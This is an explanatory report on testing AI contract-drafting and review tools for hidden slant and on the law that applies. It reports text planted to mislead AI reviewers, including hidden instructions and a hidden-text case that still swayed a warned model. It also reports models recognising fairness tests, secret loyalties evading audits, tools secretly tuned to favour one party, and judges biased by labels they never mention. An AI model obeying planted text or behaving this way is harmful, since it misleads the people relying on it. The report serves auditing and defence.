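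These estimates are rough, because a model helped identify which clauses reversed a default, and lawyers might disagree with some of the results. The rates also vary by contract type. Models were right about 98% of promissory notes but only 76% of employment agreements and 61% of indemnification provisions, so a surprising indemnity is weaker evidence than a surprising loan term.

For the booking agreement, the leading models predicted the agency's clause more than 90% of the time, partly because, under another section, a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. Without the contract, the models did hardly better than guessing. A contract that favours one side throughout will therefore make each of its harsh clauses look unsurprising. A tester can get around this by asking the question twice, once with the rest of the contract and once with only its title. The title-only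 answer is closer to the models' estimate of what is normal in the market.

The method should be able to catch a narrowed definition if the question describes a concrete event. For example, a tester could hide the definition of "Data Breach" and ask whether the liability cap applies when hackers break into servers that the vendor rents. Most models would probably answer that it doesn't, because the liability clause exempts data breaches, but under the contract's narrowed definition it does.

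However, an unfair term that is standard in the market will not be flagged, because the models predict it. A consumer would therefore need to check the clause against the law as well, for example with one of the unfair-term classifiers that researchers have trained. A flagged term may also be fair, since the licensee that got the unusual right to pass on its licence may have paid for it.

### Swapping the parties' names

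A single draft cannot show whether a tool favours suppliers in general or one supplier in particular. Anyone with access to the tool can find out by swapping the companies' names and keeping everything else the same.

1. Ask for a contract in which company X supplies company Y.
2. In a new session, ask for the same contract with Y as the supplier and X as the customer.
3. Replace the names in both drafts with "Supplier" and "Customer".
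4. Have a lawyer or a model score how far each draft favours the supplier, from −1 (the customer gets its way on everything) through 0 (balanced) to 1 (the supplier does).
5. Repeat many times and average the scores.

Let m1 be the average score when X is the supplier and m2 the average when Y is. If the tool has a slant r towards the supplier's role and a slant c towards company X, then:

m1 = r + c

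m2 = r − c

The sign of c changes because favouring X helps the supplier in the first contract and the customer in the second. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives:

slant towards the role: r = (m1 + m2) ÷ 2

slant towards X: c = (m1 − m2) ÷ 2

Suppose, using invented scores, that m1 is 0.9 and m2 is 0.5. The slant towards suppliers is then (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.7, and the slant towards X is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.2. Someone who saw only the second draft, which favours Y, would not guess that the tool is slanted towards X.

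The calculation assumes that the two slants add up, so that X gains as much from its name when it buys as when it sells, but this may be wrong. A tool with a slant of 0.5 towards suppliers, which gave X an extra 0.4 as a supplier and nothing as a customer, would produce the same two scores. Testing a contract between two made-up companies would help to tell these cases apart, because it should score about 0.7 if the slants add up and 0.5 if X gains only as a supplier. It would also help to show whether the tool favours X or disfavours Y, which can't be determined from the two original scores.

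The test needs repeated drafts in each arrangement because identical requests will produce different drafts. Suppose the scores for identical requests have a standard deviation of 0.3. With one draft in each arrangement, the standard error of the slant towards X is about 0.21, so a result of 0.2 could easily be chance. With 20 drafts in each, the standard error falls to about 0.05.

There is good evidence from other tasks that names alone can change a model's answers. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) gave 16 models sentences that contained enough information to determine the right answer, and changed only the name. They tested 1,200 companies on tasks such as judging financial risk or breaches of regulations. The models favoured Western companies and penalised defence and pharmaceutical firms. Larger models were more biased,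 though training models to follow instructions reduced the bias. None of the tasks involved drafting, so the size of any effect on contracts is unknown.

The model's maker is another name worth testing. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) examined 20 kinds of software-writing task to see whether models prefer their own maker's products. Choices that tied a project to one provider carried over into unrelated later files in up to 90.3% of cases. The nearest equivalent in contract drafting would be a contract to which the model's developer, or a company allied with it, is a party.

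Step 3 removes the names because the scoring can introduce its own bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models chose between two answers labeled by source. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" changed how often the models chose the first answer by 18 percentage points, and their explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

Scorers also need examples of each end of the scale. *ACORD* includes separate queries for seller-favourable and buyer-favourable indemnities and waivers of indirect damages, so its clauses could serve as reference points. An average over clauses can hide one disastrous term among 30 fair ones, so the tester should also report the worst clause.

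Each test needs a fresh session because a model may adapt to what it has learned about the user. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found that models selected different content for a legal summary depending on the reader's role, and warned that they could infer the role from earlier conversations even if nobody states it.

### When the test itself affects the result

Name-swap tests have a long history in research on discrimination, and a recent one shows how easily they can mislead. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five current models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The files were identical except for names that suggested a particular race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

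When the models ranked four candidates side by side, those listed first placed 0.11 places higher on average. In standardised terms, this was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. A contract tester should therefore vary which party the prompt mentions first, or an effect of name order may be mistaken for favouritism.

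When asked to explain in their own words what an undisguised ranking request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked the candidates in these requests as equal every time. They may have done so because they recognised the test or because the files were identical, and the study could not determine which. When the candidates' files also differed in quality, the models volunteered that the request was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

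In a name-swap test, the drafting tool receives each request separately, so it cannot compare the two versions. But a request about "Company X" and "Company Y" still looks like an exercise. Realistic deals with varied products, prices and dates are safer, as long as each deal is submitted twice, the second time with the names swapped.

Vohra and Ravikiran also recommend planting a known bias to check that the test can detect it. When they planted a difference of 0.50 places in the medical rankings, their method measured 0.48, but it could not reliably detect differences of 0.05 or 0.10. A contract tester can do something similar by explicitly telling the tool to favour X in some of the drafts. If the scores do not change, a result of "no slant" from the same scorer is not evidence that the tool is neutral.

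### Removing the persuasive phrases

Robert Nogacki of Kancelaria Skarbiec recommends a test for wording that might influence an AI reader without changing anybody's rights. The test produces a stripped-down text, which his essay calls the "operative version".

1. Keep the definitions, rights, obligations, caps and deadlines.
2. Remove claims that a clause is standard or balanced, descriptions of the parties as sophisticated, decorative references to legal authorities, and introductory statements about the background.
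3. Have the same model review the full and operative versions in separate sessions, with the same specific questions.
4. Give a lawyer any clause whose assessment changes.

In the machine-purchase contract discussed earlier, this would mean deleting "In line with accepted market practice" from clause 9.3. If the model then rated the clause as riskier, the phrase had probably affected its first rating.

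Experiments on AI judges suggest which phrases to look for. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) added short notes to material a model was judging. Notes phrased as assertions affected its judgments far more than notes phrased as requests to check a claim. Confident wording worked better than tentative wording, and attributing the claim to an expert worked best. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as meaningless text of the same length. On that evidence, removing "Industry experts regard this cap as standard" matters more than removing a bare mention of an industry body.

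On four of the five sets of tasks in the same experiments, notes claiming the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming it had succeeded. A drafter wants to reassure the AI reader, so the effect in contracts may be weaker than the main findings suggest.

Leaving the phrases in and telling the model to disregard them does not seem to work well, though it would be simpler. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models moved towards earlier scores they had seen, even when told to ignore them. Nogacki reports a similar result for scientific papers with hidden text. When GPT-5.2 was warned not to follow instructions in the document, it still gave papers with the hidden text an average rating of 9.82 out of 10, compared with 7.30 without it.

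The comparison can raise false alarms. Some text that looks like padding has legal effect. For example, a statement that both parties are experienced businesses can affect whether a court will enforce a clause. Nogacki therefore wants a lawyer to prepare the operative version, which makes the test expensive for a tenant. A model's answer may also change at random or because the text is shorter. To help rule this out, a tester could run each version several times and add a third version with a similar amount of harmless text removed.

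Nogacki goes further and proposes that the two sides agree on an operative version for both their AI tools to read. This would save each side work, but they would have to agree on what counts as padding. A harsh definition would remain, because it belongs in the operative version too.

### Using several models, and checking what they cite

Asking a second model is the easiest precaution, but it helps less than people might expect. If two models each miss 20% of harsh clauses and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same clause only 4% of the time. But their mistakes are not independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the general formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors:

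both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In Arbel and Hoffman's test of 119 contracts, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54. If two models each miss 20% of clauses and their errors are correlated to that degree, adding the second model would reduce the missed clauses from 20% to about 12.6% (0.04 + 0.54 × 0.16). The share would fall to 4% only if the models' errors were independent.

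Large panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent models would have. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

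Choosing models from different companies is sensible, but it does not prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on simple true-or-false claims, reading each model's answer from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models rated true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the models' activity.

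A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted the correct answer. When looking for slant, it is therefore better to have a person check any clause that even one model flags. This produces more false alarms, but they are worth accepting because reading a clause takes only a minute and missing a one-sided one can cost a great deal.

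When all the models agree that a clause is fair, asking the question both ways, as described earlier, may expose some shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues also measured this, using pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so there was no contradiction to reveal the mistake.

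Every answer needs checking against the contract itself, because a clause number beside an answer is weak evidence that the answer came from that clause. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) replaced the legal authority behind a verdict with an unrelated one and checked whether the verdict changed. On the ContractNLI dataset, it changed in only 43% to 50% of cases, although the seven models tested usually named the right authority when asked. All seven were small or medium-sized open models, so the largest commercial models may do better.

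A second model is not a reliable checker of citations. Kancelaria Skarbiec describes an August 2026 study by Apurv Verma in which models caught 93% to 100% of references to nonexistent court cases. When the case was real but the page number was wrong, they caught only 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions. A user should therefore ask for the exact words that support each answer, find them in the contract and read the sentences around them.

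A user can also test a model by changing a term in the contract and asking about it again. If the model describes a cap of twelve months' fees as reasonable, the user can change "twelve months'" to "one month's" in a copy and repeat the question in a new session. If the model gives the same answer with the same reasons, it probably did not use the number.

### Who can run each test

| Test | Someone asked to sign | Business that uses the drafting tool | Regulator |
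|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a form | Yes, with a suitable form | Yes, on a sample of its drafts | Yes, across many companies' contracts |
| Hidden clause | Possible for a few important clauses | Yes, if software automates it | Yes |
| Name swap | Rarely, because it needs the tool | Yes | Yes, if it can use the tool as customers do |
| Removing phrases | Yes, ideally with a lawyer | Yes | Yes, but more useful for single contracts |
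| Several models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tenant or small supplier who has only the finished contract can test the draft but not the tool. For most of them, it makes sense to compare the draft with a form first, then ask two or three models specific questions and check the quotations. Hiding every clause would be excessive, since testing 40 clauses on six models with ten runs each would require 2,400 answers. Someone working by hand would do better to hide only the clauses on liability, termination and similar matters, where a few words affect the most money.

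A business that pays for a drafting tool is in the best position to run a name swap. It can use its own deals, which are more realistic than invented ones, and it has a direct interest in the result if the vendor also supplies its competitors. It can also keep a fixed set of test deals and rerun them whenever the vendor changes the model or its instructions, since a tool that passed earlier could give different advice after the change.

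Regulators can compare many users' results, but they often have limited access to the tool itself. According to *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), outside auditors can typically only submit queries and observe the answers. Their queries must also resemble real use. A regulator that tests a lease assistant only with wealthy tenants and one-year leases learns little about how it treats a student looking for a room.

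Several auditors can pool their results to cover more cases, but one who works for the tool's provider could submit false figures to make the tool look fair. Pooling therefore requires some check on contributors, such as having two auditors repeat part of each other's work.

All these outside tests can miss a tool that is slanted only in circumstances the tester has not thought of. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that narrow concealed loyalties trained into the model itself can escape outside testing. A regulator with the power to demand documents should therefore ask for the tool's instructions, playbook and training examples as well as testing its drafts. An instruction such as "do not mention unless the tenant proposes it" is much easier to find in a playbook than to infer from a thousand leases.

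## What does the law do about terms a party did not spot?

A signature normally commits the signer to the whole contract, including the parts nobody read. Courts make exceptions, depending on how harsh the term is, who the parties are and whether one misled the other. It rarely matters whether a person or a model wrote the clause. Consumers get far more protection than businesses. An English judge has accepted that a person can deceive a machine, but such deception is hard to prove. No court seems to have decided a case about wording aimed at an AI reviewing a contract. The rules differ between countries, and those described here come mainly from England, the United States and the European Union.

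### The signature rule and its exceptions

The classic English case is *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934). A café owner bought a cigarette machine that did not work properly, then found that the order form she had signed excluded the seller's liability. She had not read the small print, but the court held her to it. American courts reach similar results through a "duty to read". For website terms accepted without a signature, they ask whether the user had reasonable notice of the terms and showed agreement, for example by clicking a button.

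People are bound by contracts they sign without reading, because otherwise anyone could escape a contract by claiming not to have read it. This rule assumes that people can realistically read what they sign, but Hoffman (2023), in *Defeating the Empire of Forms*, cites research that found online terms hard to read. He proposes making many of the forms used for low-value deals unenforceable, but this is not the law.

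The main exceptions are as follows.

| Exception | Test | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscionability (mainly American) | An unfair process, such as buried terms or no real choice, together with an unreasonably harsh term | The court refuses to enforce the term, or sometimes the contract |
| Ambiguity | The wording still has two reasonable meanings after ordinary interpretation | The court prefers the meaning that is worse for the drafter |
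| Misrepresentation | A false statement persuaded the other party to sign | The misled party can cancel the contract, claim damages or both |
| Unfair consumer terms (EU) | A term that the consumer did not negotiate causes a "significant imbalance" to the consumer's disadvantage, contrary to good faith | The term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract usually stands |

These exceptions would probably not help the software customer whose contract has the narrow definition of "Data Breach". The definition is clear, so there is no ambiguity to read against the vendor. American courts seldom find a contract between two businesses unconscionable. But under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, an English court can strike out an unreasonable limit on liability in a company's standard terms, even when the customer is also a company.

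A consumer in the EU is in a much stronger position. In *Aziz* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a court should ask whether a business dealing fairly could reasonably assume the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. This is close to the test of concealment suggested at the start, whether the other side would have signed after a plain explanation of the clause. National courts must also consider whether a term is unfair on their own initiative when they have the necessary facts, so a consumer can benefit without noticing the term. However, they cannot review the price or the main subject of the contract for fairness if the wording is plain.

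Section 211(3) of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, contains a similar rule. A term in a standard form is not part of the contract if the company had reason to believe that the customer would not have signed if they had known it was there. Only a few states have adopted the rule, mostly for insurance.

A newer restatement, on consumer contracts, interprets standard terms according to consumers' reasonable expectations. But Arbel and Hoffman point out that consumers' expectations come from the contracts companies give them, so asking consumers what is reasonable is unlikely to produce a term that protects them.

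### Data Act protection depends on objecting

The European Union's Data Act protects businesses too, but only against certain terms on access to data, use of data, and liability or remedies when a party breaches or ends data-related obligations. According to Maples Group's *The EU Data Act's Unfair Terms Rules*, the Act applies in every sector, even if the contract is mainly about something else.

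A term is unfair if it "grossly deviates from good commercial practice" and is contrary to good faith and fair dealing. Some terms are always unfair, such as one that excludes liability for gross negligence. Others, such as inappropriate limits on liability or terms that stop a customer from getting a copy of its own data, are presumed unfair unless the company that imposed them shows otherwise. A low cap on liability for a data breach might be unfair under these rules, but the Act's recitals tie them to making data available, and a vendor could argue that they don't cover data security.

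The Data Act's rules on unfair terms apply only to a term "unilaterally imposed" on a business, meaning that the other party supplied it and the business could not influence it "despite an attempt to negotiate it". Under the recitals, a term that one side simply provides and the other accepts was not imposed. A customer that never noticed a clause will not have tried to negotiate it, so the Act gives little help with hidden terms.

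An AI reader could flag a harsh data clause, allowing the customer to object by email before signing. If the vendor refuses to change the clause, the customer can challenge it later, and the vendor must prove that it did not impose the clause. It is unclear whether an automatic objection to every data clause would count as an attempt to negotiate.

The rules apply to contracts made after 12 September 2025. From 12 September 2027 they will also cover older contracts that have no end date or that run until at least January 2034. Their text may change before then. The EU institutions were still negotiating a wider package of amendments to digital law in October 2026, according to BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, a page from an automated legislative tracker.

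### Does it matter why the draft is slanted?

| Case | Rules most likely to help | Does intent matter? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's unprompted slant | Unfair consumer terms, unconscionability | Very little | Settled rules, with no obvious reason to treat a model's wording differently |
| A tool that one party secretly tuned | Misrepresentation, if somebody called the tool neutral | For fraud, yes, but an honest false statement can also be enough to cancel | Settled principle, apparently untested on drafting tools |
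| Wording built to mislead an AI reader | Misrepresentation or concealment | Yes, usually | Open, with an important English appeal due in March 2027 |

GPT-4's lease is an example of the first case, because it favoured the landlord though nobody had asked for that. A landlord who used it in good faith would not have misled anyone. A court would judge each clause mainly by its effect and by how the tenant came to sign, just as if a lawyer had written it.

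The law is least helpful to someone whose own AI tool drafts terms that favor the other party. For example, a customer might ask a model for a purchase agreement and get one that favors the vendor. Because the customer supplied the draft, a court may interpret any ambiguity against the customer. The Data Act also bars whoever supplied a term from arguing that it is unfair.

In the second case, the landlord's "neutral lease assistant" does not mention a fallback clause. That silence would not normally be a misrepresentation, but calling the assistant neutral probably would be. The New Law Journal defines misrepresentation in English law as a false statement by one party, or its agent, that induces the other to enter the contract. A tenant would therefore have to show that the claim of neutrality affected the decision to sign.

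The landlord could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. Sookman (2024), writing about the case, quotes an earlier Canadian judgment that treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it.

Intent affects which remedies are available. If the vendor tuned the assistant without the landlord's knowledge, the landlord's claim of neutrality was false but honest. The tenant might still be able to cancel the lease, but could not prove fraud by the landlord. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) discusses a similar problem with AI agents that buy things for consumers. If a provider knowingly deploys a system that predictably favours its own revenue, and the system presents the result as carrying out the consumer's request, fraud "cannot be ruled out".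 According to the post, such cases will probably be rare and will depend on the evidence.

### Can a machine be deceived?

In the third case, the false statement may reach only software. Pinsent Masons' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* describes how the English High Court considered this in 2007. Renault offered discounts to members of a pilots' association. A dealer placed 217 orders under the scheme, but only three came from people who qualified. An assistant at Renault typed the orders into a computer, which applied the discount.

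The judge saw no objection in principle to finding that someone had deceived a machine, provided the machine was acting for the claimant and its owner had set it up to treat the transaction differently if it received the correct information. Renault's claim still failed because it had made a profit on every car and so could not prove a loss.

The more recent decision is the Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP and others* (2025). Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, had paid about £1.4 billion in refunds on 4,170 claims that it alleged were fraudulent. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) explains that the system paid any claim in the correct form, with no meaningful check on whether its contents were true.

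The court accepted that a computer system can rely on a statement, but only if its owner designed it on the basis that the statement would be true. SKAT produced no evidence that it had designed its system this way. Its controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", and the judge found that they had caused the payments. Dechert summarises the distinction as exploiting a system versus deceiving its owner. According to 3VB, the barristers' chambers that acted for some of the defendants, the court also decided against SKAT because the claims did not contain the alleged representations.

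Contract review differs from SKAT's system because a person usually reads the AI's summary before signing. If planted text makes the summary false, that person has relied on a falsehood relayed by a machine, which is closer to ordinary deceit. A company whose software accepts contracts automatically is in a weaker position. It would need records showing what its AI reader was supposed to check and what it would have done without the planted text.

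Whether planted text counts as misrepresentation may also depend on what it says. A false claim that somebody has already reviewed a clause fits the English test for misrepresentation fairly well, because it is a statement of fact. An instruction such as "do not mention clause 9" states nothing, so it is harder to call a misrepresentation. The law of misrepresentation may therefore work best against the false claims that the guards missed in tests.

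American law has a rule that fits hidden instructions better. Under section 160 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an act intended to stop someone from learning a fact counts as asserting that the fact does not exist. Invisible text that tells an AI reader to skip a liability clause looks like such an act. The party that inserted the text would answer that anyone could have read the clause, and some courts would probably accept that. The penalties in Brazil and Connecticut do not settle the point because they concerned court filings.

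### Obtaining the prompts and using them

A party to an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from its opponent, which could include prompts, playbooks and the model's logs. England has a similar but generally narrower procedure, and arbitration often allows less disclosure. A lawyer's playbook may also be privileged as legal advice, although courts do not protect communications made to further a fraud. Logs can easily be lost before a dispute begins, because the duty to preserve them usually starts only when a lawsuit is expected. A tenant who saves the conversation with a landlord's AI assistant will at least have the part of the record that the tenant could see.

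Even after a party obtains the prompts, the court may refuse to consider them. The parol evidence rule generally stops parties from using earlier negotiations to change the terms of a complete written contract. Wang (2024), in *Prompts and Large Language Models*, works through its effect in Australian law:

- If only one side saw the prompts, they show that side's private intentions and cannot help to interpret the contract.
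- If both sides agreed the prompts, a court might use them as background when the wording is ambiguous.
- If the parties attach the prompts to the contract, they become part of it.

Wang thinks any of these prompts, even private ones, could help a court correct a mistake both parties made when they recorded their deal. No court appears to have tested this analysis.

The parol evidence rule does not normally keep out evidence of fraud. The landlord's instruction to call the assistant neutral could therefore help to prove that the tenant signed because of a lie, though it could not change what the lease means. A clause saying that neither party relied on any statement outside the contract could make a fraud claim harder. In England, the clause would not protect the landlord from liability for its own fraud, and in other cases a court could disregard it if it was unreasonable.

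*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which a drafting tool suggests clauses from a curated library, the parties approve them, and the contract includes a record of each clause's source. The record would help to trace a harsh clause, but it would not show that the library lacked a protective one.

Arbel and Hoffman propose that anyone who offers a model's reading of a contract as evidence should disclose the model, its version, the prompt and the settings, so the other side can repeat the test. The same disclosure would help if a party tried to prove a term was surprising by showing that models had predicted a different one.

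### Who answers for the draft?

Between the two parties, whoever signs the contract bears the consequences, even if their own software wrote it. It is less clear whether the signer can recover the loss from someone else. *Artificial Incompetence?* finds "no readily apparent answer" to whether the designer, the user or someone else should be accountable for harm from an AI-made contract.

English law is somewhat clearer, at least for accidents. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the statement's conclusion that professionals can be liable for using AI negligently, or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement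 on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. It therefore offers little guidance on cases where someone secretly tuned the tool or planted text.

| Who | Answers mainly to | For what |
|---|---|---|
| The party that signs | The counterparty | Performing the contract, and false statements made by its own tools |
| Its lawyer | The client | Careless drafting or review |
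| The software vendor | The business that bought the tool | Breach of the vendor's own contract |
| The model's developer | Its direct customers | Usually little else, unless the harm was foreseeable |

A lawyer may also face discipline. *Artificial Incompetence?* argues that American lawyers who rely too heavily on AI risk breaching their duties of competence and diligence. They may also breach the duty to communicate if they cannot explain to a client why they recommended a clause.

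A software vendor's standard terms probably cap its liability to customers, often at twelve months' fees. A business that loses $780,000 through a clause its drafting tool missed might therefore recover only the price of a year's subscription from the vendor.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Several provisions of the EU's AI Act affect contract-drafting tools in minor ways, but the Act neither requires a tool to be neutral nor makes a one-sided term void. It applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever those companies are based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

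| Provision | Does it reach contract drafting? |
|---|---|
| Article 5, ban on manipulation | Only if a system uses manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm |
| Article 50(1), chatbots | Yes. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious |
| Article 50(2), marking of generated text | Probably, for tools that write whole drafts, but not for those that only help with standard editing |
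| Article 50(4), disclosure of AI-written text | No. It concerns text published to inform the public |
| Annex III, high-risk systems | Not ordinary drafting, but possibly tools that decide the terms of somebody's employment |

The secretly tuned lease assistant could fall under the ban on manipulation, but only in a serious case, because a slightly worse lease is unlikely to be "significant harm". The duty to reveal that a chatbot is an AI would not help much either, because it would not tell the tenant that the assistant was tuned for the landlord's benefit.

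The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, although tools already on the market had until 2 December to mark generated text. The mark is machine-readable and may be lost when somebody copies the text into another document. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports two new prohibitions from the same date, but they cover sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, not contracts. The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III now start in December 2027.

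### Promises about AI in the contract

Because the general law leaves gaps, the parties can write their own rules. They might each disclose which AI tools they used and agree to keep the prompts until the contract ends. Disclosure tells the counterparty to look harder, but a company that says "we used AI" has not revealed its playbook. A promise about wording aimed at machines would be more valuable. An invented version might read:

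> Neither party has placed in any draft, visibly or otherwise, text intended to change how an automated system reads, summarises or assesses this contract. If a party breaks this promise, the other may end the contract without penalty and recover its losses.

This promise avoids much of the difficulty in the SKAT case. The injured party would have to prove only that the text was there and what it was for, not that its software relied on anything. The promise would also cover instructions, which are not statements of fact. It would still be hard to apply to phrases such as "in line with accepted market practice", which a drafter may have included out of habit.

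A business buying a drafting tool can ask its vendor to promise, similarly, that nobody has tuned the tool to favour another customer. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises revising the standard warranties in AI contracts because model behaviour is often opaque. A vendor that does not train its own model may be willing to promise only that it did not itself instruct the model to favour another customer.

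### Choosing a model in advance

Arbel and Hoffman propose a "choice of model" clause, which names an AI model to help settle disputes about gaps and ambiguities. It would also fix the prompts and the tools the model can use. They compare it to existing clauses that adopt an industry's standard definitions or a particular dictionary, but accept that some courts may not enforce it. If the clause doesn't specify a version, they think it should cover later versions too, so parties who want the model as it stood at signing would have to say so.

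Under the proposal, both sides can ask the chosen model before signing how it would fill each gap, then write their own term if they dislike the answer. This could expose some hidden disadvantages early. But if a party sees an unfavourable prediction and stays silent, a court must decide whether that party accepted the prediction or only wanted to avoid an argument. Arbel and Hoffman suggest allowing discovery into how the parties drafted the contract to answer this question, although they recognise that the parol evidence rule could be an obstacle.

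The choice of model can favour one side. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models judge whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules. Most tended to read the rules broadly, but the tendency varied by model and by rule. A model that reads exclusions of liability broadly would suit a vendor. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner asks whether a model treats a contract as a promise to keep or as an option to perform or pay damages.

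A choice-of-model clause also does not protect a party from a harsh term that is clearly written, and it could make a one-sided contract worse. In Arbel and Hoffman's masking experiment, the models' predictions favored the same party as the rest of the contract, so a model asked to fill a gap in a vendor's one-sided form may supply another term that favors the vendor.

Arbel and Hoffman also ask which providers would dominate, who would have access to the chosen model and at what price, but leave these questions open. They see the clauses as best suited to commercial parties who can spread the cost of drafting over many deals. A vendor with 5,000 customers can test every gap in its form and leave open only those that the model fills in its favour. A customer who signs once has little reason to pay for the same work, especially if the model needs expensive private data on past deals. A fairer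 clause would give both sides the same version of the model, with the same settings, before signing and at the drafter's expense.

The worst choice-of-model clause would name a model that the vendor controls. The Data Act may already prevent this for data terms that a vendor imposes on another business, because it treats a term as unfair whenever it gives the imposing party the exclusive right to interpret the contract. A model that decides disputes in arbitration could also count as a high-risk system under the AI Act, which covers AI that helps to apply the law in alternative dispute resolution. Neither rule was written with choice-of-model clauses in mind, and no court seems to have applied either rule to one.
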